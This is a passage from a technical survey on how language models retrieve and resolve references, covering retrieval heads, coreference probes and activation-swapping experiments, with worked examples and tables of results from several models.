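Here aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the query and key, and ωᵢ is the rotation speed of pair i. In OLMo-2, the fastest pair turns one radian per token, or about 652 full turns over 4,096 tokens. The slowest turns only about 0.6 degrees over the same distance. A match between a query and a key in the slow pairs therefore contributes almost the same amount at any distance up to 4,096 tokens.

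Bayram tested how much retrieval depends on these slow pairs by zeroing some of the 128 numbers in each of 30 OLMo-2 retrieval heads. Zeroing the 32 slowest numbers reduced accuracy from 100% to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random ones left it at 98%. The slowest 32 form 16 pairs, none of which turns by more than about 12.5 degrees over 4,096 tokens.

In Mistral 7B, removing the slow numbers from 31% of the detected heads lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, but removing them from all detected heads lowered it by 69 points. Testing too few heads can therefore make an important mechanism look unimportant. The detection method also matters, because two ways of finding Qwen2.5-7B's retrieval heads agreed on only 22% of the heads that either selected.

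Head width affects how well a model retrieves. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with the same number of attention parameters, divided among either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The models' RULER scores, measured before instruction tuning, are averages over texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Size of keys and values | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
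|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.25 | 35.93 |
| 256 | 35.46 | 36.72 |
| 512 | 41.21 | 50.93 |

The widest heads had the highest average score at every text length, though the smaller models' scores are averages of three training runs that varied considerably, and each larger model was trained only once. In the smaller models, widening only the keys and queries to 512 gave a score of 37.78, while widening only the values gave 31.28. Choosing the right token seems to have limited the models more than carrying its content.

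The number of retrieval heads hardly changed with head width. After long-context training, the smaller model had on average 7 retrieval heads among its 96 full-attention heads when the head size was 128, and about 6 among 24 when it was 512. Retrieval heads made up 7% of the narrow heads but 26% of the wide ones, so the percentage of heads is a poor way to compare how much of two models is devoted to retrieval.

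Tokui and colleagues also froze the attention matrices during long-context training. The models with the widest heads still gained 7.35 points, while those with the narrowest heads gained nothing. Other parts of a model, such as its MLPs and word vectors, evidently help determine how well its heads retrieve.

### How far the output determines a retrieval head's attention

Retrieval heads differ greatly in how widely they spread their attention. *Full Attention Strikes Back* counted the tokens needed to cover 90% of a head's attention in a 64,000-token text. The count was 21 for one head in layer 43 and 24,621 for one in layer 24. In another example, two tokens received 96.6% of a head's attention on a needle-in-a-haystack question.

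The permitted range of a token's weight should be narrow when the token receives almost all the attention and has a distinctive value vector. Pick a direction in which the needle token's value is s, every other token's value is at most c, and s is larger than c. If the head's output in that direction is o, any valid row that gives this output must put at least

b ≥ (o − c) / (s − c)

on the needle token. Suppose s is 10, the other values lie between −1 and 1 and average zero, and the head puts 0.95 on the needle token. The output is 9.5, so the weight must be between 0.944 and 0.955. If one other token has a value of 9.4, however, the lower limit falls to 0.17, because that token could supply most of the same output. Two tokens that share 96.6% of the attention may likewise have a well-determined total but an uncertain split.

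We can infer little about the weights on individual tokens from the output of the head in layer 24. Its value size is 128, so some attention row with weight on at most 129 tokens gives exactly the same output. At least 24,492 of the 24,621 tokens could therefore have had no weight. These are mathematical inferences, since *Full Attention Strikes Back* doesn't calculate permitted ranges for the weights.

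A narrow range doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the head. To test that, the investigator should mask candidate heads in groups of increasing size and compare the damage with that caused by masking the same number of other heads in the same layers.

Even a careful search of this kind may miss the head that resolves a pronoun. Most of these rules score heads while a model reads a question or writes its answer, and the others test for copying or repeated text. A head that connects "it" with "letter" when the model first reads Anna's story could score low on all of them.

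## Reading references from hidden states with probes

Researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier, on a model's hidden states to test whether the model has connected "it" with "letter". Linguists call this connection coreference, meaning that "it" and "the letter" refer to the same thing. The test doesn't require finding the attention head responsible.

To probe layer n, an investigator takes texts in which people have marked the coreferring expressions, runs the model on them and saves the hidden states of pairs of expressions after that layer. For "it" and "the letter", the probe estimates the probability of coreference as

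p = σ(f(h_it, h_letter))

Here f may be a weighted sum of the numbers in both hidden states or a small neural network, and σ again converts the result into a probability. The training data must also include pairs that don't corefer, such as "it" and "the drawer". The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on new texts, repeats the procedure for every layer and plots accuracy by depth. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019) used this design on all 12 layers of BERT-base and all 24 of BERT-large.

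A probe that uses the hidden states of both words can succeed even if no information has moved between them. If one hidden state encodes a singular inanimate pronoun and the other a singular inanimate noun, the probe can combine the two facts itself. A stricter probe uses only the hidden state at "it" to predict whether the story had a letter or a passport.

### Two summaries of the layers

Information about coreference may be spread over several layers, in which case no single-layer probe finds all of it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, therefore gave their probe a weighted average of all layers. The probe learns the weights s_ℓ, which are positive and sum to one, together with the classifier. The average layer under these weights is the centre of gravity:

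centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. The gain Δ_ℓ is the improvement in the score when layer ℓ becomes available, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

The two summaries can name different layers, as in this invented model with four layers above its input vectors (layer 0).

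| Layer | Weight in the average | Score with layers up to this one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The centre of gravity is 0.10 + 0.30 + 1.20 + 1.20 = 2.8. The expected layer is (0.20 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.08) / 0.30 = 1.6. Layer 1 is enough for most of the pairs, so it brings the largest gain, but the probe gives layer 3 the most weight, perhaps because the same information is easier to extract there. Tenney and colleagues found a similar split in BERT-large, with the gains mostly in layers 1–7 and the weights mostly in layers 9–20.

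The weights also depend on the length of the hidden states. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, the layer needs ten times the weight to contribute equally. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that the input vectors of XLNet, a relative of BERT, are much shorter than its later hidden states. Earlier researchers had concluded from the weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input vectors for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight may only compensate for the short vectors.

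They probed each layer separately instead and measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. This measure also reflects how much data the probe needs to learn the task. Without a probe, 1,000 yes-or-no answers take 1,000 bits. With the best layer of BERT they take about 218, and with the best layer of XLNet about 252, although the two models' coreference F1 scores are almost equal (91.2 and 91.3). Across five linguistic tasks, XLNet concentrated the information in earlier layers than BERT did, and ELECTRA, a related model, concentrated it in later layers than BERT. All three models have 12 layers, so even models of the same depth and general design don't concentrate coreference information in the same layer.

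### The order of tasks in BERT

An influential study by Tenney and colleagues compared coreference with seven other tasks. They reported that BERT handles the tasks in the same order as older language software: parts of speech, parsing, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. They also noted that the order often changes between sentences. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but it also found that information about parts of speech is spread across the layers more widely than the peaks suggest.

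Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically. The expected layer correlated strongly with the proposed order (0.933), but the centre of gravity did not (0.319, which could easily be chance). They also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers only rank the layers and the step from layer 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 20 to 21.

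They also question what a high expected layer means. In all eight tasks the largest gain came in the first four layers, and in six it came in the first layer. For coreference and the other tasks at the end of the order, the remaining gains were spread thinly across all the layers. Gains spread evenly over 24 layers give an expected layer of 12.5, even if nothing special happens there.

Niu and colleagues ranked each task's gains by size and measured how closely the ranking matched the order of the layers from lowest to highest. A lower score indicates a deeper task. Coreference (0.428) was slightly shallower than phrase structure (0.413) and clearly shallower than semantic roles (0.333). They conclude that the evidence for the pipeline is inconclusive and fits equally well with all these kinds of information being processed in parallel across the layers.

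They also built a probe that chooses its layer weights separately for each sentence, and trained it from 20 random starting points on ten other tasks, none of them coreference. In one task, detecting two swapped words, the layer with the highest weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. A layer number from a single run of a probe is therefore weak evidence, at least for tasks of this kind.

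### Long links and hard examples

Coreference may also have a high expected layer because its links are long. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the expected-layer calculation on the 12-layer BERT-base and sorted the examples by the distance between the first and last token involved. For coreference and three other tasks, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer distances.

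Comparing two tasks at different distances can even reverse their order. At every distance, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared dependencies spanning nine or more tokens with names spanning three to five, the dependencies had the higher expected layer. Varying the mix of distances can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks they studied. Comparisons between coreference and another task should therefore use equal distances.

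The effect of distance is hard to isolate because a longer stretch of text between "letter" and "it" usually contains more nouns that "it" could refer to. The model may also need more steps to relay information across a longer gap. An investigator can separate these explanations by placing 10, 50 or 500 tokens between the two words while keeping the number of competing nouns the same. If the probe succeeds only at later layers as the gap grows, distance is probably responsible. If it succeeds later only when the filler contains more competing nouns, competition is the better explanation.

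### Easy cues and control tasks

Many pronouns are easy to resolve without understanding the text. If a story has one man and one woman, gender is enough to identify "she". *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) compared BERT's attention heads with simple rules, such as choosing the nearest earlier expression or one that matches in number, gender and person. The best head only did about as well as a system built from such rules. A probe should have to beat the same rules on the same examples.

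Anna's story is a fairly good test item because neither grammatical matching nor distance favours the right answer, "letter". "Drawer" is also singular and inanimate, and it is closer to the pronoun "it".

Accuracy also means little without a baseline. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a small neural network to detect coreference from a weighted average of GPT-2's layers. It was right 87.05% of the time, compared with 78.33% for a baseline that always gives the more common answer. The probe therefore avoided about 40% of the baseline's errors. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, it did no better than the baseline, so it needed something that GPT-2 had learned in training.

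A probe can find the right reference without using information from context. GPT-2's input vectors may already encode that "letter" is a thing and "Anna" a person. A probe trained on layer 0 measures how accurately such facts about single words identify the reference, and only improvement over that accuracy can come from the layers above.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, the control task, which replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones. For a part-of-speech probe, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label and trains the probe to predict it. No language model could have learned these labels, so a high score would seem to show that the probe memorises well. For coreference, one could assign a fixed random answer to each pair of words, so that "it" and "letter", for example, count as coreferring in every text.

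Li, Cotterell and Sachan found a flaw in this reasoning. Their neural probe scored 94.01% on real parts of speech in GPT-2 and 69.58% on the random labels. When GPT-2 had random weights, the probe's score on the random labels fell to 45.71%. The score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, probably because a trained model makes individual words easier to tell apart. This means a control task doesn't measure memorisation alone, though it still exposes a probe that can memorise almost anything.

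They also trained a prefix that made GPT-2 itself answer the questions, then kept only the 96 heads, out of 144, that were most useful for each task. Coreference had been the deepest of the five tasks with the neural probe, but with the prefix it was the second shallowest, and parts of speech were the deepest.

### Matching requires multiplication

Part of coreference is a matching problem, since a pronoun and its noun usually agree in number and kind. Let a be +1 if the noun is singular and −1 if it is plural, and let b be the same for the pronoun. They match when ab = 1. A linear probe can only compute

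score = c + ua + vb

The scores of the two matching cases (both singular, both plural) add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two mismatched cases. So for any u and v, the matching cases can't both score higher than the mismatched ones. A quadratic probe, which can multiply a by b, solves the problem.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) measured the difference on subject-verb agreement in three small open Pythia models. They trained 30 linear probes for simple properties and applied them to each subject and verb, which gave 60 numbers per pair. They then trained three kinds of probe on these numbers to tell whether the words agree. A full quadratic probe has 1,891 coefficients, including one for every product of two numbers. The simplest quadratic probe multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part, so it has fewer than 200.

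Each score in the table is the probability that the probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe can score above 0.5 if some combinations are more common than others.

| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Simplest quadratic | Simplest quadratic minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
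| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe did worse than the simplest one because it overfitted, with nearly perfect scores on its training data.

This difference can change the first layer at which a relation seems readable. Suppose that in BERT the hidden states of "it" and "letter" both show number and kind from layer 3, but the state of "letter" doesn't mark it as the referent of a later pronoun until layer 9. A quadratic probe's accuracy could then rise at layer 3, and a linear probe's only at layer 9. This is an inference, since Lee and Kondor report the agreement scores by model, not by layer.

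Their design also shows how much a probe can compute on its own. To keep the probes from recognising individual sentences, they took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences. The model had never processed the two words together, so it could not have computed whether they agree. The quadratic probe still scored up to 0.955 by combining separate information about each word. Pairing words from different texts is also a useful control for coreference. If a probe also links "it" from Anna's story to "letter" from an unrelated one, it is matching general properties rather than detecting a link made by the model.

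### Stability under changes of coordinates

Lee and Kondor look for a principle for choosing the probe, because trial and error would make the first readable layer rather arbitrary. They start from two models that give the same outputs for all inputs. Suppose model A's final hidden state is (h₁, h₂), while model B's is (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂), and B's output matrix undoes the change. Both hidden states contain the same information. But if h₁ encodes some property, a probe limited to one number can read it in A but not in B, where h₁ is half the sum of the two numbers.

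Lee and Kondor argue that when A's and B's hidden states differ only by a change of coordinates, every probe on A's should have a counterpart of the same kind that gives the same scores on B's. Linear probes meet this requirement because new weights can always compensate for the change of coordinates. Probes limited to a few of the numbers in a hidden state, or a few products of those numbers, do not. In one experiment, a full quadratic probe converted to the new coordinates reproduced its scores almost exactly, while a probe restricted to the same 50 products as before did far worse than predicting the average.

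They also require the probes to be simple, in the formal sense that all probes of one kind must be sums of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only probes meeting both requirements are polynomials up to some chosen degree, with linear probes as degree 1 and quadratic probes as degree 2. Standard small neural networks can absorb a change of coordinates in their first layer, but they aren't simple in this sense.

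The theorem behind the thought experiment covers only the final layer. It assumes that the final hidden states vary in every direction and that the output matrix loses none of these directions. If two such models give identical output scores for every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's, with a constant shift if the outputs have biases. Hidden states at middle layers still pass through nonlinear layers, and Lee and Kondor leave open which changes of coordinates matter there. Their theorem therefore doesn't imply that two models with the same outputs link "it" to "letter" at the same layer. Their principle is a sensible but unproven convention for a probe at layer 9.

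### Entities in current models

Recent probing has moved from pronouns to entity tracking, which means following people or things and their properties. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, then changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and finally the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the final "the" in every layer of CodeLlama-13B.

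Probes for whether a given object was in the box the question is about reached an accuracy of nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers what it needs once the text specifies the box, rather than keeping a list of all the boxes as it reads. For Anna's story, this suggests probing the position where the model has to name the letter as well as the position of "it".

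They also looked for the box's earlier contents. If the model applied the changes one at a time in successive layers, the earlier contents should become readable at lower layers than the final ones. They found no such order. Interventions in the same model suggested that the middle layers carry information about the object's position in the text and that the heads that fetch it are in later layers.

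Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, probed Qwen3-32B at layer 45 of 64. They chose this layer in advance, so their study doesn't show where the information first appears. Each text described eight characters in four sentences each, and each character had one of 15 traits. At the end of each sentence, the probe could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. The model encodes these two traits in nearly unrelated directions, so a probe trained only on current characters would probably miss the previous character's trait and wrongly suggest that the information is absent.

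Bogdan and Lindsey then tested which of this information the model uses. The copy of the previous character's traits helped the model answer who came after whom. But the model relied only on the hidden states at a character's own description to answer a question such as "What is the tall entity's name?", even though the probe could also read the answer from the next character's description. The same hidden state can hold information that the model uses for one question but not for another.

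A successful coreference probe at layer 18 therefore shows only that this kind of probe can read or work out the relation from the hidden states there. The model may have made the link in an earlier layer. Lower accuracy near the top also doesn't mean that the link played no part in the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues found that the probe's results worsened towards the last layer in all three models, and they suggest that BERT's final layers give up some linguistic information to predict individual words. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends combining probes with control tasks and causal tests. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) used causal tests to find heads that affect which pronoun a model chooses.

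## Swapping activations to find where a reference is resolved

A probe can find a reference in a hidden state even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Suppose Anna's story now has two objects. It begins "Anna put the letter in the drawer and the passport in the bag." After forty words about other things, one version continues "She went back to the drawer for it" and the other "She went back to the bag for it." The versions differ only in the word that determines what "it" refers to. They have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up one to one.

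An investigator runs the bag version (the donor) and saves the hidden state at "it" after layer 18. They then run the drawer version (the host), put the saved vector in the same place and run the remaining layers. If the model answers that Anna went back for the passport, the vector was sufficient to redirect the answer. In a removal test, the investigator replaces the vector with zeros, an average or a vector from an unrelated text. If the model can no longer answer, the original vector was necessary. Both conclusions depend on the rest of the network, which may contain a backup or supply other information that the swapped vector needs.

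A swap can also have a partial effect. Let m be the logit of "passport" minus the logit of "letter", where a logit is a token's score before the final softmax. The share of the gap that the swap closes is

effect = (m_swap − m_host) / (m_donor − m_host)

If m is −4 in the host, 4 in the donor and 2 after the swap, the effect is 6/8, or 75%.

One swap is rarely enough to find where a reference is resolved, because the information moves between tokens from layer to layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes swaps in models such as OLMo-2-13B, using pairs of sentences like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Swaps worked at the word "linguist" in early layers and at the final token in late layers. If a swap at "it" fails in layer 30, the information may therefore already have moved to a later token.

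### Forming the question and finding the entry

The hybrid models that Zeng and colleagues studied show how much the choice of test matters. The task is again to look up one word's partner in a list of eight pairs. In Qwen3.5-9B, every fourth layer uses full attention, and layers are numbered from 0.

They first cut the model off after each layer in turn and sent the hidden state straight to the output step. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model's score, retrieval stayed at 0 until they included layer 19, a full-attention layer, which raised it to 0.67. With 24 layers it reached 0.94. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks rose gradually and were only 0.47 with 24 layers.

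This suggests that retrieval happens in layer 19, but the test can't show what the layers below it contributed, because they were all intact. Zeng and colleagues then removed the linear attention in layers 16 to 18. Layer 19 almost stopped attending to the right entry, but the model still got every answer right because full attention layers 23 and 27 compensated. The correct value's logit lead over a wrong one still fell from 23.8 to 11.6. The 1-billion-parameter Granite 4.0, like Qwen3.5-0.8B, lacks this redundancy, and removing the corresponding layers cut its accuracy to 0.00.

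Removing layers 0 to 2 reduced accuracy to 0.01, but swapping their output at the final token never changed which entry the model chose. The model needs these layers for every answer because they preserve the identity of the words, which a simple linear map applied to each token could do equally well. Swapping the output of layers 16 to 18 almost always redirected the answer. Ranking layers by the effect of removal would therefore put layers 0 to 2 at the top and layers 16 to 18 near the bottom, while ranking them by the effect of swapping at the final token would reverse that order.

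Zeng and colleagues ran the model with and without layers 16 to 18, then recomputed the attention in layer 19 using the query from one run and the keys from the other. The right entry received the most attention in only about half the prompts when the query came from the run without these layers, but in every prompt when the keys did. The three linear layers therefore mainly affect the query.

The linear layers also hold which word the question asks for. Copying their recurrent state from the donor just before the final token redirected 99% of answers, but swapping only the input to the block at the final token redirected none. Retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B happens in two stages, with layers 16 to 18 forming the question and layer 19 looking up the entry.

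The arrangement changes with model size. The table lists the linear layers that build the query, the full attention layers they guide, and the results of removing or swapping all of those linear layers together.

| Qwen3.5 model | Linear layers | Full attention layers | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 12–14 | 15, 19, 23 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 12–14 | 15, 19, 23 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
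| 4B | 16–18 | 19, 23, 27 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 16–18 | 19, 23, 27 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | Five blocks between 32 and 50 | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | Three blocks between 24 and 34 | 27, 31, 35 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The removal figures for the 0.8B and 9B models differ slightly from the 0.13 and 1.00 in the main experiment. In models up to 9B, the first listed full attention layer influences the later ones, so a single block can guide all three. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different full attention layers, and no single block can redirect the answer. Size alone doesn't determine the amount of redundancy. The 27B model lost no accuracy after removal, but the 35B-A3B model, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, lost most of its accuracy.

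### Swapping the parts of attention separately

When swapping a whole head or layer changes the answer, the cause may be a change in where the head attends or in the values at those positions. Suppose that a head's value is 1 at "letter" and −1 at "passport". In the drawer version of Anna's story, it puts 0.9 of its attention on "letter" and 0.1 on "passport", so its output is 0.8. In one donor story, Anna goes to the bag, which reverses the weights. In another, she still goes to the drawer, but the letter and the passport have changed places, which reverses the values. The head's output is −0.8 in both donor stories.

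| Difference in the donor story | Output after swapping the weights | After swapping the values | After swapping the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to the bag | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| The objects have changed places | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Swapping the whole output gives −0.8 in both cases, so only the separate swaps distinguish them. The investigator can further divide the attention weights into the effects of the query, which specifies what to match, and the keys, which determine which tokens match it.

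Swapping attention weights also directly tests whether a head's output would change if it attended elsewhere. The new weights come from a real run, so the model's queries and keys can produce them. If the head's output doesn't change, the two rows of weights differ only within the null space.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that attention weights strongly affect the model's output. In their prompts, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The model must then swap the items in boxes S and R and name the item in box R, which is now the sock. In Gemma-2-9B, they replaced only the attention weights of one group of heads at the final token, using weights from a prompt whose answer was in the position "rabbit" holds here. This raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control, the weights came from a prompt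 with different objects but its answer in the same position as "sock". The logit of that prompt's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The attention weights therefore carried the answer's position and not the object.

They then shifted the queries of these heads by the average difference between prompts that need different positions. This changed which entity received the most attention in 47% of cases. Shifting the keys instead changed it in 31%, but shifting both changed it in only 12%, because the shifted query again matched the shifted keys of the original entity. In two Llama models, shifting the queries had almost no effect, while shifting the keys changed the most-attended entity in about a third of cases. So models that solve the same task can depend on different parts of the attention calculation.

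In other cases, the effect comes almost entirely from the value vectors. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B combines pieces of a word by splitting words that the model normally receives as single tokens. After "po" and "or", the late hidden state was close to that of "poor", but after "err" and "or" it was far from that of "error". They copied activations from successful runs into failed ones that ended in the same piece, and measured how much closer the late hidden state came to that of the successful run's word.

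Swapping the attention output of layer 1 at the last piece closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Three heads accounted for most of this effect, which came almost entirely from the value vectors at the first piece. Swapping queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing, probably because these heads attend to the preceding token in both runs and only the content there differs. Comparing the attention maps of the two runs would not reveal this difference.

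The information moves only one token in these examples. In words of up to six pieces, the middle pieces pass it to the last one.

### From a pointer to a name

A model may identify which object "it" refers to before retrieving the object's name. In the first two-object story, a swap can't distinguish these two steps, because the donor and the host contain the same letter and passport. A better donor contains different objects, such as a ticket in the drawer and a key in the bag. Suppose the donor's "it" refers to the key. If the host's output after the swap is "key", the vector carried the word. If the output is "passport", the vector carried a pointer to the second object or to whatever is in the bag.

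Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The host's answer was "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the donor's was "tea", the first drink in its own. When the researchers replaced the host's hidden state at the final token with the donor's in any layer from 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the host story. The vector therefore carried the drink's order in the story, not its name. From layer 56 onward, the same swap gave "tea" in all 80 test cases.

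They call this process a lookback. At each drink in the story, the model stores a copy of the information about the drink's character and container. This copy serves as an address. When the model reads the question, it forms a matching copy, called the pointer, and attention compares the pointer with the stored addresses. The first lookback retrieves the right drink's place in the order of drinks, and the second uses that place to fetch the drink's name. The table shows which of the model's 80 layers carry out each step, according to the swaps.

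| Layers | Position | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their order in the story |
| 33–38 | Drinks | Order of the drink, with its character and container |
| 34–52 | Final token | Order of the drink that answers the question |
| 56 onward | Final token | Name of that drink |

By this account, the model identifies the right drink about 20 layers before it has the drink's name. If Llama-3-70B handled Anna's story the same way, a report that the model resolves "it" in layer 34 and a report that it does so in layer 56 could both be correct.

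Order is a less reliable signal when a text has many entities. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale" and "Joe loves jam". Its donor prompts made three possible signals predict different answers: the position of the group, the word in the question and a direct pointer to the answer word. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the final token collected this information in layers 16 to 18. Position almost fully determined the answer for groups at the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two signals.

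A formula that combined all three signals predicted answer probabilities that had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A formula using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every entity as equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A pointer test with only two objects, like the one for Anna's story, can therefore overstate how much the model relies on order.

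A swap might also work only with particular names. To control for this, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates the difference between two pointers from half of the entities and adds it to prompts about the other half. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) likewise uses new entities when it changes the order signal in queries and keys.

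### Choosing and interpreting pronouns

Two causal studies from 2026 examine pronouns directly, but both test which pronoun the model produces next, not how it resolves one already in its input.

Dang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the likely next word is "them", and versions with "bike" in place of "sister", where "her" is more likely. Only layer 23 of the model's 28 attention layers directly affected the probability of "them", mainly through two heads that attend to the people the pronoun could refer to.

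Swapping these heads' keys or values at "sister" strongly reduced the probability of "them", but swapping the query at the final token had no effect. In the study of hybrid models, by contrast, the query determined the answer. The prompts probably explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues kept the list the same and changed the question, whereas Dang and colleagues changed a word in the context and kept the ending the same. A swap can only reveal the effect of something that differs between the two prompts, so neither result shows that queries or keys matter more for reference in general.

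A head in layer 13 comes closer to the link in Anna's story. It attends to "John" at "he" and to "Mary" at "her". When Dang and colleagues added "them", it attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". Intervening on this head changed about 25% of the probability difference. So the model has a head that links pronouns to people, ten layers below the head that selects the next pronoun. But the link spans only a few words, and the evidence for what the head does comes mostly from its attention map.

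Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested whether models keep using the right pronoun for someone after a sentence about another person. A text might use "his" for a technician, then "she" for a customer, and then mention the technician again. To choose the next pronoun, the model may link "he" to the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about the occupation.

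The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the hidden state to swap and leaves the rest unchanged. For the link between person and pronoun, the best layer to swap was 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10 in Gemma-2-9B and 14 in Qwen2.5-7B. The swaps gave the expected pronoun in 78%, 100% and 74% of cases, respectively.

These rates are less convincing than they look because the three explanations often predicted the same pronoun. On a dataset designed to separate the correct link from the other two, Gemma's rate fell to 52%. Qwen's rose to 93%, but swaps trained for recency and stereotype also succeeded in at least 95% of cases. When the researchers modelled the pronoun probabilities as a mixture of the three mechanisms, leaving out the correct link hardly worsened the fit in most models and sometimes improved it. Recency and stereotype therefore seem to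 explain more of the models' behaviour than the correct link does.

Removing heads at the final token gave mixed results. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, removing the 11 heads that best carried the person and pronoun together cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing random heads had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 11 such heads did no more damage than removing random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one head that copies the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. That head had been interfering with the correct answer, so a necessity test that measures only drops in accuracy would miss its importance.

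### Compensation by later layers

Removing a component from a language model often harms its performance less than expected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which a later attention layer contributed substantially more to the answer after an earlier one was removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

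It may seem that the later components switch on when something is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were responding to the earlier component all along. Instead of only removing a neuron's signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at −1 it behaves as it would for the opposite kind of statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later component follows a nearly straight line:

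E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The later component contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed. A removal test compares only these two values, so the component seems to have started helping, although it followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths not used in the fit. The task involved single statements, so it is uncertain how well the rule describes retrieval from distant text.

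The compensation in Qwen3.5-9B also uses a signal already present in the intact model. According to Zeng and colleagues, linear-attention layers after layer 19 carry a weaker signal about which entry the question asks for. The signal from layers 16 to 18 normally dominates, but without it the weaker one is enough for layers 23 and 27 to find the entry. An investigator could test for such a backup by removing linear attention from both the later layers and layers 16 to 18, and by recording logits and attention as well as accuracy.

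### Effects spread over several layers or positions

Swapping one layer at a time can miss a mechanism completely. In Qwen3.5-9B, swapping the output of layer 16, 17 or 18 alone never changed the answer, but swapping all three together nearly always did. Removing any one of them also left accuracy at 99% or higher. In the 1-billion-parameter Granite, by contrast, a swap in layer 23 alone redirected 93% of answers.

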